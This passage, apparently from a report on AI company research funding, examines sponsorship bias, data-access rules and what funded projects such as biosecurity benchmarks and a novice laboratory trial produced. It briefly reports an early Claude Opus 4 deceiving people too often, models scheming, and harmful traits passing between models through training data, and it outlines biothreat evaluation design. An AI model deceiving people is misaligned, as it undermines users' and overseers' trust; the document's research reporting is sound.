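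The objection about trust also applies to programmes with excellent terms. A family that refuses to meet a scientist funded by OpenAI may not care that the scientist was free to publish. Routing the money through a public fund might help, though possibly not if the fund's website displays the company's logo.

### How the companies can reply

The most serious reply concerns privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and crimes, often including other people's names. Removing the user's name from such a record doesn't make it anonymous. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user from her searches. EU law gives health information extra protection, and a company that released thousands of conversations about suicide could be sued by the people it was trying to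 help.

This is a good argument against publishing the records, but Matias and Epps are asking for controlled access. EU privacy law allows research on sensitive data under safeguards. Researchers could analyze the records on a secure computer and take away only statistics, as they do with medical and tax records in several countries. In a US copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, OpenAI argued that handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations would violate users' privacy. A judge ordered it to hand them over anyway, with identifying details removed and under a protective order, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. If lawyers can examine conversations under those conditions, researchers at a university hospital probably can too.

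OpenAI has also shown that a study can use conversations without anyone reading them. For a 2025 paper on emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's software classified more than three million conversations and produced totals. OpenAI could run an outside researcher's software in the same way. The researcher would have to trust that OpenAI had run it on the right data, but an auditor could check this.

A company can also reply that it gives researchers access to its models, which is more practical. This is a strong argument for research on how chatbots behave. Anthropic's grantees can test how Claude responds to thousands of simulated users without risking anyone's privacy, and they can repeat the test on the next version. But simulated users have no health outcomes to study, and researchers would need usage records to learn which conversations people have with chatbots. Linking those records to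 medical histories, with patients' consent, might show how people's health changed afterwards.

If every scientist refused company money, some useful studies wouldn't happen. The demand for OpenAI's mental health grants suggests that many researchers lacked better options. Applying for a government grant often takes close to a year, and a chatbot can change several times in that period. But these are better reasons for researchers to take the money than for OpenAI to set the terms it did. OpenAI could have offered the same $2 million with an outside panel and a publication requirement, at almost no extra cost.

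### Data with the company's permission: Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-known attempt to give outside scientists a social media company's data began in August 2020, when Meta agreed to let academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 other academics to join them.

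Meta accepted stronger terms than any in the table above. It paid for the research but not the academics' time, and it had no right to veto their findings. The academics had the final say over the papers on which they were lead authors. The teams registered their plans before they analysed the data, which made it harder to drop an unwelcome result. Meta's own staff handled the raw data to protect users' privacy.

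The first four papers appeared in Science and Nature in July 2023. In one experiment, researchers gave a random group of consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first, instead of Meta's algorithmic feed. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platforms and seen more political content, but the researchers detected no significant change in how polarised their views were.

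Meta had also agreed to let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the project from the inside. In *Independence by permission*, published in Science, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the arrangement shouldn't be a model for future collaborations. Meta's staff understood its systems far better than the academics, who could only ask for data they knew existed, and Meta had little reason to volunteer the rest. The project also needed Meta's permission, which the company could refuse to give for another study.

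In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in Science that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, during the experiment. They estimated that the changes cut users' exposure to untrustworthy news by about a quarter. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, and its result may not apply to normal times.

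Company collaboration does have one big advantage, because only the company can change a product for a random half of its users. OpenAI, for example, could test whether reminders to take a break reduce distress, which an outsider would struggle to show as convincingly even with perfect records of ChatGPT's past use. The best arrangement for such an experiment might copy most of Meta's terms and add a commitment to run further studies and an outside engineer with the right to inspect the systems.

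### Data as a legal right: the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, lets researchers request non-public data without depending on a company's goodwill. They can request it to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental health and to children. The article covers services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

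The national regulator first checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, can protect the data, and need what they are asking for. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide access. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

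These conditions would improve several rows of the table. A regulator approves the researchers, publication is compulsory, and the company can't reject a project because it dislikes the question. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But enforcement can be slow. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

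Legislators wrote the law for online platforms and search engines, so it is less clear how it applies to chatbots. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In December 2025, when Matias and Epps were writing, European regulators were still deciding whether OpenAI would have to provide data. Readers can check for any later decision in the Commission's public list of designated services.

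A reader who finds ChatGPT on that list should also check what the designation covers. If it covers only the search feature, OpenAI could argue that a long conversation about suicide falls outside it when ChatGPT never searched the web. Those conversations matter most to the families suing the company. OpenAI could avoid this dispute by opening the records voluntarily, as Matias and Epps suggest.

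Article 40 also provides no funding. A team with access to millions of records would still need statisticians, clinicians and secure computers, and company grants are one of the few quick sources of money for them. But the law requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests and to disclose who funds their work. A regulator might decide that a grant from OpenAI breaks the independence requirement, so anyone who hopes to use the law to study ChatGPT should ask the regulator before accepting one.

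## Testing whether the sponsor shaped the findings

A grant's terms show how a company could influence the research. Finding out whether it did requires comparing results to look for a sponsor effect, a systematic difference between the findings of industry-funded research and other research. In medicine, sponsored studies report results favorable to a product about a quarter more often than independent studies do. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in research on AI safety or wellbeing, but most of its causes aren't specific to drug research, and very few require scientists to lie.

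### How results can shift without fraud

A sponsor can influence a whole field through the questions it pays for. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of food industry-sponsored projects. Of these projects, 40% focused on lack of exercise and only 10% on highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, so each project could be sound, yet together they could still draw attention away from the sponsors' products.

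A sponsor can also shape findings by choosing which scientists to fund. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection". In research on irregular heartbeats, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look good, such as measuring whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. The money helped those scientists publish and rise in the profession. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

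A sponsor's preferences can also influence study design. In one paper on users' wellbeing, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as statistically significant if p was below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in ten. The 2020 election studies used a stricter standard. In one of them, votes for Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform, with a p of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised p to 0.076, which was too high to count as significant in that study but would have met Meta's threshold for benefits. The correction was good practice, and the problem is that Meta's researchers used a looser standard for favorable results.

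Companies can also publish only their successes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook described a failed attempt to reduce hate speech, though it has presumably made some.

Self-censorship is the hardest influence to detect, because a study that nobody proposed leaves no record. A scientist who hopes for a second grant may choose a safer topic without being asked. Company employees have more to lose. In 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru objected and left the company, which said she had resigned, though she said she was fired.

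### Measurements from medicine and nutrition

The best measurement comes from trials of drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions.

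Sloppy methods don't explain the gap, since sponsored trials were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often, so part of the effect seems to come from how authors describe what they found. Some of the rest could have an innocent explanation, since a company has good reason to run trials of drugs it already expects to work. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an industry bias exists.

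The medical evidence is weakest on harms. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported them, and the confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is consistent with an effect in either direction or no effect. Harm is the main question in wellbeing research on chatbots, so the strongest medical evidence concerns the questions least like those in AI research.

The effect also seems to grow with the sponsor's share of the money. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a sharper contrast in studies of milk, juice and soft drinks. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by the drinks industry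 had an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did. If funding made no difference, all seven would fall among those 19 by chance less than 1% of the time.

Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that the drugs' average effect was more than twice as large in studies without industry money. This is weak evidence, since only three of the studies had industry funding alone, but it makes sense because an over-optimistic animal study could lead a company to waste hundreds of millions on human trials. The same logic suggests that an AI company wants accurate tests of whether its next model will leak customers' data, and that its interest in accuracy is weaker once a product is on sale and families are suing.

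### Undisclosed ties in technology research

Readers can only allow for sponsorship that authors disclose. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or collaborated with their staff. They counted ties from the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found that 49% of the papers had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20% of all the papers disclosed one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

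The 49% figure measures contact with industry, not bias. Only 21% of individual authors had a tie, but the share of papers is higher because one author with a tie is enough for a paper to count. Bak-Coleman and colleagues didn't test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies.

Company ties did vary by topic. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. That fits the theory that companies prefer studies of users to studies of products, though the scientists may have had those interests before they had any ties to a company. The share of mental health papers with ties was about average.

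The true figures are probably higher. The researchers compared public records with the CVs of journal editors and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which an editor had company funding. About a third of the 80 editors they studied had a company tie. Two of the researchers disclosed that they belong to a university centre that has taken money and computing credits from Microsoft, which suggests how hard it is to find people in this field with no such connection.

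AI research is at least as close to industry. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), Bosten and Kleinberg found that more than a quarter of natural language processing papers had an author from industry, and in 2024 more than a third did. They looked only at employment, so they would have missed an academic with an OpenAI grant.

### The tobacco industry's promise

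In January 1954, American cigarette makers placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". Doctors had already linked smoking to lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, convinced the companies' chief executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. The aim was to amplify the scientists who doubted the link.

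Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. It would have passed several of the checks a reader might apply to an AI pledge, because it had a clear purpose, paid grants to reputable universities for decades, and had a board of scientists review ordinary applications. Much of the work was good biology, but little of it examined whether cigarettes caused cancer. The organization also funded "special projects" that bypassed the board.

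Litigation and whistleblowers eventually exposed the companies' internal documents. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, these showed that the industry had known about the dangers of smoking and hidden them. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research based on the documents to 1995, 41 years after the advertisement. The council closed under a legal settlement in 1998. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had committed fraud and barred them from re-creating the council. The judgment's contents list, on vLex, includes a section on joint research directed by "executives and lawyers", with entries for the special projects and for developing witnesses. Kessler wrote that lawyers had "played an absolutely central role" in the scheme (CNNMoney, 2006).

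Sponsorship could have a very large effect on published findings. Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. That is a ratio of about seven, while the ratio for drug studies is 1.27. Drug trials have set outcomes and regulators who inspect the data, whereas someone writing a review decides which studies to believe.

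AI companies are in a different position from the cigarette makers of 1954 because their products have large benefits and the evidence on whether chatbots damage mental health is still thin. No internal document made public so far seems to show an AI company funding research to create doubt, but tobacco's critics also had no such documents for the first four decades.

### Instagram's awards and the court ruling

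Instagram (2018) named three winners of its first research awards that December. One project was a study of whether the app had "a positive effect" on people's offline networks and wellbeing. In its next call, which was more balanced, Instagram (2019) invited research on experiences that "foster or harm" wellbeing. Six researchers at five universities won up to $50,000 each. The money came as unrestricted gifts, so Instagram had little formal control over the work.

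Under the call, Instagram would not consider any proposal that needed data from Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp. Meta's own researchers could use that data, and in one study they found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. An outsider could not easily have discovered that without seeing the feeds.

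Matias and Epps cite a court ruling alongside these awards, but it supports a narrower claim than theirs about pressure from Meta's leaders. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia wrote about lawyers rather than leaders. She discussed four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, more than three years after the awards.

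What Williams described is still serious. Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two of the documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable. The third was about efforts to block or redesign research on harm, and the fourth was about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. On 23 October 2025, Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents. Conversations with lawyers are normally confidential, but Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams stressed that the court was not deciding whether Meta had actually done this.

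Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, defended Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), arguing that lawyers often review drafts to stop one employee's speculation from reading like the company's conclusion.

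A federal judge in California disagreed with Williams, ruling in January 2026 that the same four documents could stay confidential (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that Meta had kept the earlier versions, so the families and states suing it could see every change, and that there was no sign it had destroyed evidence. In July the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's orders (MLex, 2026, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*), though it would have done so only if Williams had been clearly wrong.

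The California judges were asking whether evidence had survived, which is a reasonable question for a court but leaves out much of what matters to science. A state judge in Los Angeles held that lawyers may advise in confidence on the direction of future research and on whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence. Under that ruling, a lawyer can lawfully talk a company out of a study, because a study that was never run leaves no evidence to destroy. The public then never learns what the study would have found.

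At a federal trial in August 2026, lawyers for the states said that Instagram's in-house counsel had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before its chief executive saw it. The chief executive replied, "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*. In a separate trial in Tennessee, a Meta analyst defended keeping user research private, saying an earlier leak had shown that people would misinterpret it, Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports. Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). A court may therefore never decide whether the company followed its lawyers' advice.

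This case shows how a company can support both internal and external research and still leave the public poorly informed. The external researchers were free to publish but had no data, while the internal researchers had the data but worked under lawyers' scrutiny. None of this shows that Meta influenced the six award winners.

### Unwelcome findings in AI research

Company-backed AI research sometimes produces findings that reflect badly on the company. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. Their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused heavier use. The same year, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an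 outside testing group, examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against releasing that version because it deceived people too often, and Anthropic published the advice.

These cases show that the companies don't suppress everything, but they don't show that the average finding is unbiased. In the drug example above, 36 of every 100 sponsored studies would still be unfavourable, so a defender of the industry could list many of them despite the bias. Judging such a list requires knowing how many studies the companies funded in total, including unpublished ones.

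It is also hard to tell which findings a sponsor would not want. A report that Claude can scheme embarrasses Anthropic, but it also suggests that Claude is powerful and Anthropic is honest, and it may strengthen the case for rules Anthropic supports. Evidence that ChatGPT worsens teenagers' depression has no such benefits for OpenAI. Any sponsor effect in AI research should therefore be easier to find in wellbeing research than in research on catastrophic risk.

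Too few studies exist so far to measure how company funding affects findings. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the sponsorship effect in drug trials, a researcher would need about 200 company-funded studies and 200 independent ones on similar questions. OpenAI's mental health programme would fund only 20 studies if each received the maximum grant.

### The cost to scientists' credibility

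When bereaved families refuse to talk to company-funded scientists, as Matias and Epps found, their refusals can also distort a study's results. Suppose 100 families have lost someone who confided in a chatbot, and 60 blame the company. If those 60 refuse to take part, a funded scientist will interview only the 40 who don't blame it. The sample will make the product look safer, and no statistical correction can fully recover what the missing families would have said.

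A judge will rarely exclude an expert witness because of an old grant, so the damage depends on how far the jury discounts the testimony. Lawyers can cite the tobacco companies' interest in "witness development" as an ugly precedent. Experts who testify for families face similar questions because the families' lawyers usually pay them, often more than the $5,000 minimum of an OpenAI grant. But a witness chooses to accept a fee for a particular case, while a young scientist who takes a small grant may not realise that it could limit what they can do ten years later.

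A scientist can reduce the damage by telling participants about the funding before they agree to an interview, and by reporting how many refused because of it. A scientist who expects to work with bereaved families may do better to decline the money.

### Checking a single paper

A reader with one funded paper can't measure a sponsor effect, but can check how much room there was for one.

1. Read the funding statement, then look up the authors' CVs and the company's lists of grantees. Model credits, data access and joint papers count as well as cash.
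2. Look for a preregistration, a dated plan that the authors filed before their analysis. Compare its main outcome with the one in the abstract. One of Meta's election studies disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. If the company could see the data before anyone filed the plan, the plan is weak protection.
3. Find out whether an outsider could repeat the analysis. For a test of a chatbot, that takes the prompts, the scoring code and the exact version of the model. If the company supplied usage data, check what it held back.
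4. Read the results before the conclusions, and see whether they match.
5. Find independent studies of the same question. If they disagree with the funded one, compare who took part, how long the studies lasted and how the authors defined harm.

How much to discount a reassuring result depends on the size of the likely bias. Suppose a reader thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. An independent study would report "no harm" 80% of the time if the chatbot was harmless and 30% of the time if it was harmful. One such report should raise the reader's confidence that it is harmless from 50% to 73%. If sponsorship makes a false "no harm" report 1.27 times as likely, as in the drug studies, confidence should rise only to 68%. But if funded researchers behave like the tobacco industry's reviewers, 94% of whom found a harmful thing harmless, a "no harm" report can't raise it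 above 52%. A funded chatbot study with a fixed plan and open data should probably be discounted by the smaller amount. A funded review article, or a study of private records that nobody else can see, should be discounted much more.

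## Tracing what the funded research produced

Unbiased research can still change nothing if nobody uses it. A grant affects what a company does only if three things happen. First, the grant has to lead to an output, such as a paper or a test. Then someone has to use that output, for example by running the test on a new model. Finally, the result has to contribute to a decision, such as adding a safeguard or delaying a release. At each step, weak evidence is easy to mistake for proof.

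| Link | Good evidence | What a reader might mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to output | The funder names the work, or the work names the grant | A paper by someone who has a grant for different research |
| Output to uptake | A developer publishes its model's score on the test | A citation in another paper |
| Uptake to decision | The developer states that the result affected a release or a safeguard | A decision that simply came after the test |

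The later links, between research and company decisions, are harder to prove. Researchers usually publish their work because they want credit for it, but a company rarely explains which test results changed a decision.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the clearest links between funding and results runs from the AI Safety Fund to new safeguards on one of Anthropic's models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* names the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as work the fund supported. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, built the test to find out whether AI models can give practical help with dangerous laboratory work on viruses.

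SecureBio developed the test's 322 questions with dozens of virologists. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a photograph or microscope image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to *Biological weapons development* on TakeOverBench, a site that tracks benchmark scores, the questions cover knowledge that matters in the laboratory but is hard to find on the web, and other experts reviewed them.

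Götting and colleagues (2025), who built the test, gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them search the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model the researchers tried, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

Experts score so low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. If a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly 74% of the time, they will get about 22% of questions right. At 85% per statement, they will get about 44%. So although the model scored twice as high as the experts, its advantage on any single statement may have been much smaller.

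### From the test to a safeguard

There is strong evidence that AI labs use the VCT. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public biorisk benchmarks that labs use most often. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Red Team* that Claude went from below expert level on the test to comfortably above it within a year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a 2026 safety report, has a section on virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI's 2025 reports describe that evaluation as 350 questions from SecureBio.

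Developers don't all use the same questions, so their scores may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that need no images, and puts the full test at 279 questions instead of 322. A model that handles text well but images badly would score higher on those 107 than on the whole test.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists about ten evaluations of biological and related risks, including virology questions with images. After running them, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain biological or related weapons.

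The VCT was therefore part of the evidence for adding safeguards, but without it Anthropic would probably have made the same decision with less confidence. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, emphasised that the model had done better than its predecessors at advising novices on producing biological weapons, an ability the VCT doesn't measure.

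OpenAI made a similar choice for a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI describes the decision as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. SecureBio's questions may have contributed, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention them. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI used the questions, but only weak evidence that they affected its decision.

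The test also becomes less useful as models improve. A score below the experts' is a reason to think a model can't replace them, but once every leading model outscores them, another high score adds little. Anthropic has since moved on to a harder question, whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design a new weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's answer for that model depended mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from it. The VCT was most useful for only a year or two, which is still a good return for a set of 322 questions.

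Better reporting would make the last link easier to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for safety reports, includes sample wording for explaining which threat a test relates to and what result would concern the developer. If Anthropic had also published how much weight it gave each evaluation of Claude Opus 4, readers wouldn't have to guess how much the VCT mattered.

### The trial with laboratory novices

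A high VCT score shows that a model can answer an expert's questions, but not that it can make a beginner competent. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, paid for a trial to find out whether a model could do this, with support from the Packard Foundation.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks, including measuring liquids, growing cells and producing a harmless virus. The tasks resembled the steps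 for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters in the success rate with AI to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

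Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six fewer days. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

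The trial suggests why a VCT score can overstate the danger from beginners. People who know what matters wrote the test's questions, which are well phrased and often include an image. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and a novice would struggle to notice the errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

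The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies whose models it tested. The Forum had promised that an "independent advisory board" would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. The board authorised publication, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. A finding that AI greatly helped novices would have been both more dangerous to publish and more embarrassing for the companies, so if the board had withheld it, outsiders would have struggled to tell why. But the researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the Forum had announced the trial, so people would have noticed if no results appeared.

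Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, six months after the last session. If companies have used the results, their safety reports since then should mention them. A company might cite the trial as a reason to relax its safeguards, but the researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The models they tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

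### The bacterial benchmark

The AI Safety Fund also supported Nemesys Insights, a research company, in developing a benchmark on bacterial weapons. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) worked with ten biosecurity experts to identify 117 tasks that an attacker might have to carry out, including practical ones that most biology tests leave out, such as avoiding the police. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) cut more than 7,000 candidate prompts to 1,010, looking for those that would show whether AI gave an attacker more help than an ordinary web search.

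The only published test of the benchmark seems to be the developers' own. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran it on an open-source model, which they left unnamed because it refused so few of the prompts. Fifteen experts rated 942 answers. On a measure that required an answer to be hazardous, accurate and complete, 10% passed the lower threshold for concern and 1% passed the higher one. The researchers judged the model's risk relatively low.

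Another of the paper's measures needs correcting before anyone relies on it. It counts answers that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete. The overall figure at the lower threshold is 47.6%, but the figure for each of the nine prompt categories is above 75%, and an average can't be lower than every number that goes into it. The model would get a C on this measure based on the overall figure, but an F based on the category figures. Only someone with access to the ratings could work out which is right.

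The benchmark is only partly public. The Forum had said that the dataset, an evaluation tool and the papers would come out after a review of whether publishing them could help an attacker. The papers, published in December 2025, omit the full list of tasks, which only vetted users can see, and details of four of the nine categories. The paper on the pilot doesn't announce that the dataset will be released. This caution is reasonable, since the researchers feared the list could serve as a blueprint.

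The need for expert marking is probably another obstacle to uptake, besides the limited release. A computer can mark the VCT, but experts have to read hundreds of long answers to mark this benchmark, which is a lot of work for a company that releases a new model every few weeks. No developer seems to have published a score on it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which presents a newer biosecurity test, cites both the VCT and the bacterial benchmark, but a citation doesn't show that anyone used either to make a decision.

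### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI launched the Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, offering $10 million for outside research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a partner in the programme. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for fellowships worth $150,000.

There is little public record of what the money produced. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), one author acknowledges an OpenAI Superalignment grant. Its many authors between them also thank Open Philanthropy, Google, the US National Science Foundation and several others. The paper is about tools for governing AI, such as ways to check what a developer has done, rather than about controlling superhuman systems. The grant may have paid for that author's time without being meant for this paper.

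A programme of this size could have paid for between five large grants and a hundred small ones, so there must be other outputs. Finding them would mean searching the acknowledgements of individual papers or getting a list from OpenAI.

A more basic obstacle to uptake was that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, the most likely user of the research, in May 2024. Applications had closed only that February, so most grantees could not have finished anything by then. Other OpenAI staff or other companies may have used the findings, but nobody seems to have published an example of a decision they influenced. This may be the strongest reason for a funder to say in advance who will use the research it pays for.

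### Company fellowships

A fellowship pays for a person's time instead of a particular project. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* points out that this was a few hours after The New Yorker published a critical investigation of Altman. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and a mentor from OpenAI. Each should produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the time the programme ends on 5 February 2027, so it is too early to count the outputs.

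Under the fellowship's terms, fellows receive credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. They can therefore study how a model behaves, but they can't easily check how OpenAI trains its models or monitors them for dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic's fellowship has a longer record. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues, several of whom worked through that programme, trained one model on lists of numbers written by another. When the model that wrote the numbers had been made to prefer owls, the model trained on them came to prefer owls too, even though the numbers had nothing to do with birds. Companies often train new models on text from older ones, so harmful traits could be passed on in the same way. That makes the finding an important output, but proof that companies have used it would require one of them to say that it had changed its training as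 a result.

Fellowships also supply companies with employees. A fellow who later joins a company's safety team may do more good there than any paper would, but the move also benefits the company and leaves one fewer person doing outside research.

### OpenAI's mental health grants

OpenAI has not named the winners of its mental health grants, but researchers sometimes disclose their own funding. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 people's reports, two authors declare mental health research funding from OpenAI. They don't name the programme, so the funding may or may not come from the December 2025 programme.

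According to the paper, the OpenAI funding was unrelated to the study and the company had no role in it, so the study is not an output of the grants. It is still relevant to Matias and Epps's worry that company money will compromise future critics. Two funded scientists published a paper about the harms of chatbots and disclosed the funding, so the money evidently doesn't silence everyone.

No paper seems to credit the mental health programme itself yet. The winners learned of their awards by late January 2026, so a small study could be finished by now, but one that had to recruit patients and be accepted by a journal would probably take longer. If nothing has appeared by early 2028, two years after the awards, that will be much more worrying.

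Safety reports are also a good place to check whether companies have adopted the research. OpenAI's report for GPT-5.5 Instant has a section on mental health tests in which simulated users put pressure on the model. If a grantee builds a better test of this kind, it should eventually appear in such a section, with the grantee's name.

### Why counting papers misleads

The bacterial benchmark resulted in three papers and the VCT in one, because the bacterial benchmark's developers described a single project in three parts. The VCT has nevertheless been used far more widely. A funder that wanted a higher paper count could encourage its grantees to divide their work in the same way.

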